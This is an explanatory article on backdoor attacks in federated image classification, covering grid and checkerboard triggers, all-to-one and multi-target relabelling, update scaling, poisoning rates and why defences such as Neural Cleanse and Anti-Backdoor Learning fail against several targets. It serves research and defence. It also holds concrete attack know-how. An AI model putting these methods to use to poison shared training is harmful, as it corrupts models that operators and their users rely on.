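# Grid-pattern triggers and all-to-one label poisoning in federated learning backdoor attacks

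## How a poisoned client can plant a backdoor in a shared image classifier

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate participants, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because people's photos and typed messages are valuable for training but too private to collect. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2021 Google's Gboard keyboard was using federated learning to predict the next word and Apple's Siri was using it to recognise speech.

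Because the data stays private, only the client can check what it trains on. A malicious client can stamp a small pattern, the trigger, on some of its images and label them all "bird". If enough of the effect of this training remains after the combining step, the shared model will classify any image with the pattern as a bird but still classify other images correctly. Researchers call such a hidden rule a backdoor.

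### One round of training

An image classifier is a function that takes in the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer. The function contains a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training sets them with the help of labelled images. The training program takes a small group of images, a batch, and computes a loss: a number that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the labels. It then works out the gradient, the direction in which the loss would rise fastest, and moves the weights a short distance the opposite way. One such gradient step on a batch $b$ is

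$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $\ell$ for the average loss on the batch and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Nothing in this step tests whether the labels are true. If 5 images in a batch of 64 carry the trigger and the false label "bird", then 5 of the 64 terms in the gradient push the weights towards treating the pattern as a bird, and the other 59 push towards ordinary, correct classification. A large network can usually satisfy both demands at once.

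Federated averaging (FedAvg), the basic combining rule, joins many such local trainings together. At the start of round $t$ the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current weights $w_t$. Client $k$ takes a number of gradient steps on its own $n_k$ images and arrives at its own version of the weights, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages these versions:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

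with $n$ the number of images held by all the clients in the round. This is the form that McMahan and colleagues gave. Many backdoor experiments give every client equal weight instead. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences in federated learning, explain why: under the original rule a malicious client could gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset. With $K$ clients in the round, and $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ for the update from client $k$, the equal-weight rule in its simplest form is

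$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k$$

A toy example with invented numbers shows how averaging weakens a poisoned update. Suppose ten clients take part, one of them malicious, and a single weight, now at 0, controls how strongly the trigger counts as evidence for "bird" (a real network would spread this over many weights). The nine honest clients have no images with the trigger, and their training happens to move the weight by −0.01 each. The malicious client trains on images stamped with the trigger and moves it by +0.50. The server computes (9 × −0.01 + 0.50) / 10 = 0.041, so the shared model receives about a twelfth of the malicious client's change. If the malicious client then drops out and the honest clients keep moving the weight at the same rate, it is back near zero after four rounds. If the malicious client keeps taking part, the increases can add up. It could also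 multiply its update by ten before sending it, which is the simplest way to offset the averaging.

The original weighting, which is based on how many images each client reports, would give the attacker another way to increase its influence. If nine honest clients hold 500 images each and the malicious client claims to hold 4,500, its share of the average rises to one half and the model weight rises to 0.245.

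### What the server can see

The server receives model updates but never the images or their labels, so it cannot check the training data for a checkerboard pattern or for dogs labelled "bird". McMahan and colleagues pointed out that even an update can leak private information. In a simple text model, for example, the non-zero gradients can reveal exactly which words a user typed. Some systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic procedure that shows the server only the combined result. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) stress in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that the server can then neither notice an odd update nor trace it to a client.

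Dao and colleagues assume a server that sees each client's update unencrypted but has no clean images on which to test the result. Most work on robust aggregation, which limits the influence of unusual updates, requires at least this much access to individual updates. Even with this access, malicious updates are hard to identify because honest clients hold very different data and so send very different updates. Drawing on that variety is the reason for using federated learning.

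### What counts as a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) set two conditions for a backdoored network. First, it must reach the accuracy the user demands on the user's own validation images, or the user will reject it. Second, for every input $x$ that contains the trigger, it must return a class $l(x)$ that the attacker chooses and that differs from an honestly trained network's output. In an all-to-one attack, $l(x)$ is the same target label for every image.

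Each condition has its own measure. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, and an evaluator should compare it with the accuracy of a model trained without the attack. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from non-target classes that the model assigns to the target label. For example, if a test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes and the target is "bird", the evaluator excludes the 1,000 birds and adds the trigger to the other 9,000 images. If the model classifies 8,100 of those as birds, the ASR is 90%. Including the birds would inflate the ASR. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported a backdoor accuracy of 10% for one attack that had failed completely, because a tenth of the images really were birds.

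Label flipping changes only the labels, for instance by marking dogs as cats, and adds no trigger to the images. The model then misclassifies ordinary dogs, so any test on dog images will reveal the problem. An earlier attack on collaborative learning, by Shen and colleagues, poisoned 10% of the training data and made the model misclassify a target class 99% of the time, but Gu and colleagues pointed out that a validation set would have exposed the damage. The standard backdoor also uses false labels, but it ties them to a trigger pattern that honest test images do not contain.

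Other attackers want only to make the model less accurate. Shejwalkar and colleagues study these untargeted attacks, which reduce accuracy on arbitrary inputs and require no change to the images at test time. In one of their experiments, poisoned data from 0.1% of clients cut a handwriting classifier's accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, a loss that a backdoor attacker would want to avoid.

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, computed to make a finished model misclassify it, and it requires no tampering with training. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, notes that backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature to require control of both training and test data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore call pixel-pattern backdoors strictly weaker than adversarial examples, since an attacker who can alter the image at test time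 could fool an untouched model anyway. Gu and colleagues had earlier argued that adversarial examples resemble bugs, which developers may learn to fix, whereas a backdoored network is doing what networks are designed to do, recognising a property of its input and responding to it. A fix for adversarial examples therefore need not remove backdoors. That is a reason to study backdoors separately, but it doesn't answer the objection for a model that nobody has hardened against adversarial examples. A stamped pattern is still convenient for the attacker, because once the backdoor is in place, using it takes no further computation and no access to the model.

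### What the attacker controls

The weaker kind of attacker can change only a client's data. NIST calls this data poisoning. For example, they might add doctored pictures to a phone's gallery while the phone runs the genuine training software. The software still sets the batches, the learning rate and the number of steps, and it sends back the result unaltered.

In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software as well as its data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues let this attacker change the local training procedure and its settings, alter the weights before submission, and switch approach from round to round. The attacker cannot change the server's combining rule or the honest clients' training. In their image experiments, an attacker with 1% of the clients and full control of training and submission did as well as an attacker who had 20% of the clients but could only poison their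 data.

Published experiments do not always distinguish between an attacker who can change only the data and one who also controls local training. Dao and colleagues class the fixed-pattern trigger as data poisoning, yet the attacker in their tests has full control of local training and places 20 poisoned images in every batch of 64. An attacker limited to the data could set the poisoned share of the local dataset, but ordinary shuffling would make the number of poisoned images vary from batch to batch. Judging the risk to a real system therefore requires knowing how much control the attacker had when the attack success rate (ASR) was measured.

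The assumed number of malicious clients also deserves scrutiny. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that leading attack papers let the adversary compromise up to 25% of clients, which for Gboard, with about a billion installations, would mean 250 million Android devices. They consider 0.1% practical for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Their experiments cover untargeted attacks, so they do not establish how well backdoors work at these rates. The objection still applies to the work of Dao and colleagues and to the toy example above, which both give the attacker 10% of all clients.

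### The image collections and how experimenters divide them

Nearly all the evidence on grid triggers comes from simulations, in which one machine runs all the clients and splits a public dataset among them. Five datasets appear repeatedly in these simulations.

| Dataset | Content | Image size (pixels) | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 28×28 | 10 | 70,000 |
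| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, shoes and bags, greyscale | 28×28 | 10 | 70,000 |
| FEMNIST | Handwritten digits and letters, greyscale | 28×28 | 62 | 805,263 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, colour | 32×32 | 10 | 60,000 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, colour | 15×15 to 250×250 | 43 | over 50,000 |

*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) copies the format of MNIST exactly so that researchers can switch to a harder task without changing their code. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and "bird" is one of its classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The GTSRB images vary in size, so experimenters have to rescale them for a network with a fixed input size.

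FEMNIST is the only one of the five with a natural division into clients. Caldas, Duddu and colleagues (2018) made it in *LEAF* by splitting an existing collection, Extended MNIST, by writer into 3,550 clients with about 227 images each. The class count comes from *Federated Meta-Learning with Fast Convergence and Efficient Communication* (2018), and the image size from a description of Extended MNIST in *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization of high dimensional data* (2023). Caldas and colleagues consider artificial divisions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 unrealistic, but most backdoor papers still use them.

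The usual artificial division relies on the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of proportions that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw a class mix $q$ for each client from

$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

where $p$ is the class mix of the whole population and $\alpha$ controls how alike the clients are. As $\alpha$ grows, every client's mix approaches $p$; as it nears zero, each client ends up with a single class. With ten equally common classes, a class makes up 10% of a client's data on average, and the standard deviation of that share is about 3 percentage points at $\alpha = 100$ but about 24 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Hsu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with 500 images each, and FedAvg lost accuracy as the clients grew less alike, most sharply when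 they came close to one class apiece.

Backdoor papers use different values of $\alpha$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 0.9, while Dao and colleagues use 0.5 and found another paper that used 0.2. The same value can also produce different amounts of skew. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by the class proportions, so 0.5 becomes 0.05 for each of ten classes. A program that assigns 0.5 directly to every class produces a much milder skew, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

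### From BadNets to federated learning

Gu and colleagues studied backdoors in centralised training. In their scenario, a user pays an outside company to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on a private validation set. Their first experiments added a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, to the bottom right corner of MNIST digits. That corner is dark in every clean image, so a clean image could not set off the backdoor by accident. They tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 pairings of a true digit with a different target digit. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained on clean data, and the backdoored network missed the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. They then trained a traffic sign network to associate a yellow square with speed limits. It classified a photograph of a real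 stop sign bearing a yellow Post-it note as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

A federated client supplies only one update among many, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 that this can be enough to plant a backdoor. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Their main image backdoors, which they called semantic backdoors, were triggered by features of the scene instead of a stamped patch, so they worked on unedited images at test time. The attacker relabelled cars as birds if the cars were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a vertically striped wall. A single malicious client, selected for one round, sent a scaled-up update that immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without harming accuracy on the main task.

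They also tested a BadNets-style pixel pattern, with 5 poisoned images in each batch of 64 and "bird" as the target label. The scaled-up update planted this backdoor too. Poisoned data alone failed, and the 10% figure it produced counted only real birds. Dao and colleagues later had more success without scaling the updates. They stamped a fixed 5×5 pattern on 20 images in each batch of 64 and gave the attacker 10 of 100 clients over 300 rounds. Against plain FedAvg on CIFAR-10, the ASR averaged 58.2% over the last 30 of those rounds.

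## The grid trigger and other fixed pixel patterns

The bright pixels that Gu and colleagues added to digits and the 5×5 patch that Dao and colleagues stamped on CIFAR-10 images are both fixed-pattern triggers. The attacker chooses the pixels in advance and uses the same ones on every image and in every round. One formula covers them all. Let $x$ be the clean image, $p$ an image of the same size that contains the pattern, and $m$ a mask with one number for each pixel. The triggered image is

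$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

where $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. A value in between mixes the two, as in blended triggers, which lay a faint picture over the whole image.

The grid trigger is a small checkerboard, usually 3×3 pixels, near a corner. On a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image, its mask is 1 at the nine positions where the last three rows cross the last three columns, and 0 at the other 1,015. If the attacker uses a mid-grey of 128 and a white of 255, the nine pattern pixels could be

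$$\begin{pmatrix} 255 & 128 & 255 \\ 128 & 255 & 128 \\ 255 & 128 & 255 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the bottom right pixel of the clean image has the value 90. The formula gives 0 × 90 + 1 × 255 = 255, so the pixel turns white. A pixel outside the patch with the same value gives 1 × 90 + 0 = 90 and does not change. The attacker has overwritten 9 of 1,024 pixels, or 0.9% of the image. The share is the same for a colour image, which stores three numbers per pixel, because the patch replaces 27 of 3,072 numbers. The patch completely replaces the pixels under it, so it looks the same on every image.

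### How the checkerboard became the "BadNets" trigger

Researchers often call this checkerboard the BadNets trigger, but Gu and colleagues described only bright pixels and, in their introduction, a small "x". Their MNIST attacks relabelled one chosen digit as another or raised every digit's label by one, so they were not all-to-one.

*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), a paper about removing backdoors from trained networks, uses the checkerboard and the single target label together. To test their removal method, the researchers first trained networks with six kinds of backdoor. For the one they called BadNets, they stamped a 3×3 checkerboard with pixel values of 128 and 255 in the bottom right corner of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave all of these images label 0. The resulting network assigned label 0 to every triggered test image (an ASR of 100%) and had a clean accuracy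 of 85.65%. They named the pattern "gridTrigger" and the labelling "all2one" in their published code.

Later that year, the same six people reused these settings in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021), putting the grid on 10% of the training images and choosing one target label per dataset. They attributed a "black-white checkerboard" to BadNets, although the pattern in their earlier paper was grey and white, with about half the contrast. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the name BadNets alone which pixels the attacker used. Users of BackdoorBench, a public collection of attack and defence code, can even generate a different trigger and still run the attack as BadNets.

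The 3×3 grid reached federated experiments through such shared code. Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, took their attack settings from BackdoorBench and had a single malicious client use the grid. By 2026 corner patches were so common in this field that Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) objected to them in *Beyond Corner Patches*. They argue that a synthetic patch looks unlike the rest of the scene, and that defences that group or compare updates can isolate its effect more easily than the effect of a natural-looking object. A defence that stops the checkerboard may therefore appear stronger than it is.

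### Checkerboards, bars, squares and crosses

The word "grid" can also refer to four short bars in two rows of two, the trigger used in the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) of Xie and colleagues. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) explains that each malicious client trains on only one of the bars, and the attacker later stamps all four on a test image. The original image shows through the gaps between the bars, and the attacker can change the spacing. By contrast, the nine pixels of a checkerboard touch each other, and every malicious client uses the whole patch.

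Squares and crosses fit the same formula with a different mask or pattern. A solid 3×3 square has the same nine-pixel mask as the checkerboard but fills it with one colour. An "x" or a plus sign drawn within a 3×3 square takes up five pixels. On the black background of an MNIST digit, a black and white checkerboard with white corners is identical to a white "x", because its four black squares match the background. The grey squares in *Neural Attention Distillation* would remain visible there.

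Dao and colleagues scaled their patch with the image and used only 4×4 pixels on the smaller FEMNIST images. They also gave their distributed trigger the same total number of pixels as their other patterns, so that a larger trigger could not explain a better result. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) turned 32 pixels of a 28×28 sketch white, one of the largest recent patterns on small images. The table compares these sizes. The length of the bars is only an example.

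| Trigger | Image size | Pixels overwritten | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bright pixel | 28×28 | 1 | 0.1% |
| "x" or plus sign within a 3×3 square | 32×32 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3×3 checkerboard or solid square | 32×32 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 3×3 checkerboard or solid square | 28×28 | 9 | 1.1% |
| 4×4 patch | 28×28 | 16 | 2.0% |
| Four bars of 1×6 pixels | 32×32 | 24 | 2.3% |
| 5×5 patch | 32×32 | 25 | 2.4% |
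| White corner pattern | 28×28 | 32 | 4.1% |

Published results do not show which shape works best. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, the checkerboard and a 3×3 square with pixel values computed from the network both reached the maximum ASR of 100%, so their scores cannot show whether one is more effective. The checkerboard attack also poisoned twice as many images as the square attack.

### Why a network learns the patch so easily

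A network that learns to recognise birds must cope with different species, poses and backgrounds, but the checkerboard is always the same nine pixels in the same place. In the attacker's data, every image with the checkerboard has the target label, so the pattern predicts that label perfectly.

The gradient shows what this does to training. The last layer of a classifier takes a list of features, numbers that earlier layers have computed from the image, and multiplies them by weights to get a score for each class. Consider the weight that links feature $j$ to the target class. Over a batch of $n$ images, its gradient is

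$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\pi_i - s_i)\, h_{ij}$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the value of the feature for image $i$, $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the target class, and $s_i$ is 1 if the image has the target label and 0 if it does not. Suppose the feature has the value 1 when the checkerboard is present and 0 otherwise. In a batch of 64 with 5 poisoned images, 59 of the terms are zero. The other five are all negative, because $\pi_i$ is below 1 and $s_i$ equals 1. If $\pi_i$ is 0.1 for each of them, the gradient is 5 × (−0.9) / 64, or about −0.07. Training moves the weight the opposite way, so it rises, and no clean image pulls it back down. A feature that responds to wings has no such easy path. Birds push its weight for "bird" up, aeroplanes push it down, and the two effects partly cancel.

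This calculation assumes a checkerboard feature that earlier layers must first produce. That is also easy when the trigger is a small patch in a fixed place. In the MNIST network of Gu and colleagues, the first-layer filters each covered 5×5 pixels, enough to contain a whole 3×3 patch, and after training some of them responded specifically to the trigger. In their traffic sign network, where the sticker appeared at different sizes and angles, they found no such filters in the first layer, but they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the sticker was present. They suggest that this network's detector may have formed over several layers.

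Li and colleagues measured how much faster a network learns poisoned images than clean ones. For each of nine attacks, they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, trained a WideResNet on the result, and recorded the average loss on clean and poisoned images separately. In all nine cases, the loss on the poisoned images fell much faster during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six attacks, including the grid, it was almost zero after two epochs. It fell faster for attacks with a higher ASR and when they poisoned more images. Li and colleagues regard this fast learning as a weakness that an attacker cannot easily avoid, since a trigger that is hard to learn would need more poisoned data.

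Li and colleagues found that deleting the images with the lowest loss works poorly as a defense, because some poisoned images keep a high loss and many clean ones eventually reach a low one. After 20 epochs of ordinary training with the grid, only 26% of the images in the lowest 1% by loss were poisoned. The researchers therefore changed the training to push an image's loss back up whenever it dropped below 0.5. Clean images then stayed near that value while poisoned ones still fell below it, and all the images in the lowest 1% were poisoned.

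These experiments used central training, where one party holds all the data. In federated learning, the fast drop in loss would happen on the malicious client's device, where the server never sees it. The finding suggests that one or two epochs of local training, a common amount in a federated round, may be enough for the malicious client's model to learn the patch. Whether the shared model keeps it depends on how the server averages the clients' updates and how often that client takes part in later rounds.

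### One malicious client, every tenth round

In 2023 Qin and colleagues tested the grid trigger with an attacker who could only poison the data on one client. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and trained for 1,000 rounds with ten clients in each. The malicious client stamped a 3×3 grid on the lower right of half its training images and labelled those images as class 9, "truck". It took part in every tenth round, as a client would on average if the server chose ten of the 100 at random. This fixed schedule removed the luck of client selection without giving the attacker extra rounds.

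Only 275 of the 50,000 training images, or 0.55%, carried the trigger. In the rounds that included the malicious client, they made up roughly one in twenty of the images in use, and in the other nine rounds out of ten there were none. The backdoor still took hold under plain FedAvg:

| Network | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89.2% | 78.1% |
| Small network with two convolutional layers | 76.5% | 74.4% |

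These figures are averages over three runs. Qin and colleagues also tested the grid on FEMNIST with 200 clients, where it had the highest ASR of the four triggers they compared. On CIFAR-10, a blended trigger did better than the grid with ResNet-18 and roughly matched it with the small network. They took the gap between the two networks as a sign that larger models may be easier to backdoor. This is weak evidence, because they compared only two networks, which differ in design as well as size.

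The ASR figures may be slightly too high, because Qin and colleagues do not mention excluding test images that already belong to the target class. If a tenth of the test images were trucks and the model classified all of them as trucks, an overall rate of 89.2% would mean 88.0% for the other classes, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.880 = 0.892. The same correction would lower the small network's rate from 76.5% to 73.9%, and the conclusion would still hold.

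A single attacker who only changed data thus did better here than the ten in the tests of Dao and colleagues, who controlled their own training and reached 58.2%. The difference can't be attributed to the pattern, because the attacks differed in other ways. Qin and colleagues ran the attack through all 1,000 rounds and poisoned half of the client's images, whereas Dao and colleagues attacked a model that had already converged, for fewer rounds and with a smaller share of poisoned images. The data-only pixel attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which failed, used an even smaller share. In the 2023 test, the malicious client also returned every tenth round until training ended, so the result is little evidence of how long the backdoor would have lasted without it.

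### Stamping before or after preprocessing

A person who shows a triggered image to a deployed classifier can change only the image itself. The classifier's software then prepares the image for the network, usually by normalising it. A common method divides each pixel value by 255, so that black becomes 0 and white becomes 1, then subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$:

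$$z = \frac{x/255 - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Dao and colleagues found that most of the attack implementations they examined add the trigger after this step. They call this an error because it does not match what happens when someone uses the finished model.

With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, normalisation maps black to −2 and white to 2. If a program stamps a checkerboard of zeros and ones after normalisation, the zeros correspond to a mid-grey brightness of 0.5 and the ones to a light grey of 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. The network therefore learns a grey checkerboard with a quarter of the intended contrast, and an attacker who later puts a true black and white checkerboard on a photograph is using a different trigger. If the program writes 255 for white instead, the stamped pixel corresponds to a brightness of about 64 on a scale that ends at 1. No image file can contain such a pixel. The measured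 ASR will still be high if the test program makes the same mistake as the training program.

Dao and colleagues' main example is A3FL, an attack that optimises its pattern during training. Its official code limits poisoned inputs to between −2 and 2, which is exactly the range of real pixels after the full normalisation above. Dao and colleagues say this range is impossible because normalised inputs must lie between 0 and 1, but that limit applies to inputs that have only been divided by 255. Their objection to the order of the steps does not depend on this point. They report that A3FL became significantly less effective once they had corrected the code, but a plain checkerboard might lose more or less effectiveness than an optimised pattern. An evaluator can avoid the problem by stamping the trigger on the original image and then preprocessing it like any other.

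Random changes to the training images, known as augmentation, can also weaken the backdoor. Many training programs flip or crop images at random to make a network more robust. A flip moves the patch from the right corner to the left, and a crop can shift it or cut it off. Li and colleagues turned augmentation off for this reason when they trained their backdoored networks, but an attacker who controls only a client's data can't. Results from training without augmentation may therefore overstate how well the grid trigger works.

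### When the feature extractor is frozen

Everything so far has assumed that the network can learn to detect the patch. Many developers now start from a network that someone has already trained on a large image collection and let federated clients adjust only its last layer. The earlier layers, the feature extractor, stay frozen. Write $F(x)$ for the list of features that the extractor computes from an image, and $w_t$ and $w_c$ for the last-layer weights of the target class and some other class. Stamping the image changes the target's lead over the other class by

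$$(w_t - w_c) \cdot \big(F(x') - F(x)\big)$$

If the extractor computes the same features with and without the patch, the second bracket is zero, and no choice of last-layer weights can create a backdoor. The attack also fails to generalise if the patch shifts the features in unrelated directions on different images, because the same weights have to work for all of them.

Perifanis and Pavlidis tested this situation in October 2026 for a summer school on federated learning. They took MobileNetV4, a small image network pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it centrally to sort Quick, Draw! sketches into ten classes, reaching 97.5% accuracy. They then froze everything except the last layer, which has 12,810 of the network's 970,762 weights, and had ten clients train that layer with FedAvg for 50 rounds. All ten took part in every round.

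Each malicious client turned the same 32 pixels white in the bottom right corner of 20% of its sketches and labelled those sketches "donut". The pixels formed a solid patch rather than a checkerboard, made up of a 4×4 square with a two-pixel band above it and another to its left. Preprocessing enlarged each 28×28 sketch to 256×256 and kept the central 224×224, which removed a margin equal to 1.75 original pixels on each side. The patch began one pixel from the border, so the crop trimmed its outer edge. This happened in both training and testing, so it created no mismatch between them.

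| Malicious clients | Triggered share of all training images | ASR after 50 rounds | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.4% | 97.6% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| 30% | 6.8% | 21.9% | 97.3% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 31.3% | 97.1% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 54.7% | 96.8% |

Even without an attack, the model classified 0.4% of the stamped sketches as donuts, so one malicious client in ten had almost no effect. In the last row, every client was malicious, so there were no honest updates to dilute the backdoor, yet the ASR reached only 54.7%. Averaging therefore can't explain the low ASR. Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute the slow growth to the frozen extractor, because the last layer can use only whatever trace of the patch the existing features carry.

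That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly by running the same attack with the extractor unfrozen. They also ran each setting only once, and the ASR was still climbing when training stopped. With half the clients malicious, it rose from 27.3% to 31.3% over the last ten rounds, so a longer run would probably have produced a stronger backdoor. A patch that moved the features further or more consistently than a white block does on a drawing made of white lines might also have produced one.

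## All-to-one relabelling and the alternatives to it

A poisoned image is a stamped picture with a false label, and the attacker's rule for choosing the label decides what the trigger will do later. The rule is a function $G$ that takes an image's true class $y$ and returns the class the attacker wants once the trigger is present. In the all-to-one attack, $G$ has the same value for every class:

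$$G(y) = t \quad \text{for all } y$$

where $t$ is the target label. Other attacks keep the trigger and change only this function. A source-specific attack moves a single class $s$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$G(s) = t, \qquad G(y) = y \ \text{ for } y \neq s$$

An all-to-all attack moves every class to the next one on the list, and the last class to the first. With $K$ classes numbered from 0, that is

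$$G(y) = (y + 1) \bmod K$$

Gu and colleagues used this map when they raised every digit's label by one. An attacker can also sort the classes into groups and give each group its own target, so $G$ takes $X$ different values, with $X$ between 1 and $K$. The table shows all four maps applied to CIFAR-10, and the grouping in the last column is only an example.

| True class | All-to-one | Source-specific | All-to-all | Three targets |
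|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 aeroplane | bird | aeroplane | car | deer |
| 1 car | bird | car | bird | deer |
| 2 bird | bird | bird | cat | ship |
| 3 cat | bird | cat | deer | truck |
| 4 deer | bird | deer | dog | ship |
| 5 dog | bird | **bird** | frog | truck |
| 6 frog | bird | frog | horse | truck |
| 7 horse | bird | horse | ship | ship |
| 8 ship | bird | ship | truck | deer |
| 9 truck | bird | truck | aeroplane | deer |

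In clean-label poisoning, the attacker stamps only images that already belong to the target class, in this case birds, and hopes that the trained model will classify every stamped image as a bird. All the labels are correct, so a person checking them would find nothing wrong.

A fixed checkerboard is poorly suited to this approach. By the gradient formula for the last layer, each stamped image pushes up the weight between the checkerboard feature and "bird" in proportion to $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model already assigns to "bird". For a dog falsely labelled "bird", $\pi$ might be 0.1 and the push 0.9. For a real bird, $\pi$ might be 0.95 and the push only 0.05, eighteen times weaker, because the model already recognises the bird by its wings and beak. In *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025), malicious clients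 avoid false labels differently, by computing a faint, image-sized trigger for each class that captures the features of that class.

### What the network has to learn

Suppose a trained model gives a score of 10 to an image's true class and 0 to the other nine, then predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose also that the trigger adds a fixed amount to each class's score, whatever else the image shows. For an all-to-one backdoor, adding 11 to the "bird" score is enough to make the model predict "bird" for every image with the trigger, so the network only has to detect the trigger.

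Fixed additions can also produce a source-specific backdoor from dog to bird, but it is harder to tune because the trigger must be strong enough to change the label of every dog and too weak to change any other. Suppose the patch subtracts 10 from the "dog" score and adds 5 to the "bird" score. A stamped dog then scores 0 for "dog" and 5 for "bird", so the model classifies it as a bird. A stamped cat still scores 10 for "cat" and is classified correctly, but its lead over "bird" has halved, and a cat that the model was unsure about could be misclassified as a bird. If the attacker stamps only dogs, no training image shows another stamped animal with its correct label, and the model may learn the simpler all-to-one rule instead.

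*Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested a source-specific attack with 20 clients, four of them malicious. The malicious clients stamped images of class 0 and labelled them as class 8, which turns aeroplanes into ships on CIFAR-10. Under plain FedAvg, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, the ASR was 99% on CIFAR-10, 98% on MNIST and 83% on Fashion-MNIST. A high ASR on stamped aeroplanes does not show whether the model would also classify a stamped truck as a ship.

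With two or more targets, fixed additions no longer work. In the last column of the table, stamped dogs should become trucks and stamped horses should become ships. The patch would have to add more to "truck" than to "ship" for dogs and the reverse for horses, which a fixed addition cannot do. The all-to-all map has the same problem. The network therefore has to recognise both the trigger and the true class and combine them, which is harder than detecting a patch.

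### Several targets for one trigger

Because the task is harder, researchers have generally expected attacks with several targets to succeed less often, and most work on defences has ignored them. In their AAAI paper *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues dispute that these attacks are weak. They trained ResNet-18 networks centrally on CIFAR-10 and put a 3×3 white square on 5% of the training images. For ten targets they used the map $y + 1$, and for two, five and eight targets they drew the maps at random. They applied six published defences to each backdoor. The table gives the average ASR over five runs, without a defence and with three of the six.

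| Targets | No defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 86.0% | 90.3% | 79.3% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 78.4% | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 87.4% | 81.2% | 87.8% | 47.1% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 79.0% | 86.4% | 5.8% |

Without a defence, adding a second target lowers the ASR by 8.2 percentage points, and adding the next eight lowers it by only 2.5 more. This fits the argument about scores, in which the difficulty begins with the second target. Some of the loss also reflects the network's ordinary mistakes. The extended version of the paper (2025) gives a clean model's accuracy as 91.7%. A backdoored network that always detected the square, but recognised the true class only that often, would reach an all-to-all ASR of about 92%, not far above the measured 86.7%.

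Poisoning fewer images weakened the attacks, especially those with several targets. When the attacker poisoned 0.2% of the training images (100 of 50,000), the all-to-one attack still reached an ASR of 87.8%, but the ASR fell to 50.7% with five targets and 43.8% with ten. In an all-to-one attack, all 100 images train the model to predict the same label, while an all-to-all attack has only about ten images for each of the ten class changes.

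The defences failed because their designers assumed a single target. Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on loss falling rapidly on poisoned images. According to the extended version, this happened only with one target, and with ten targets the loss was higher on poisoned images than on clean ones. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for one that is unusually small, but with several targets no class stood out.

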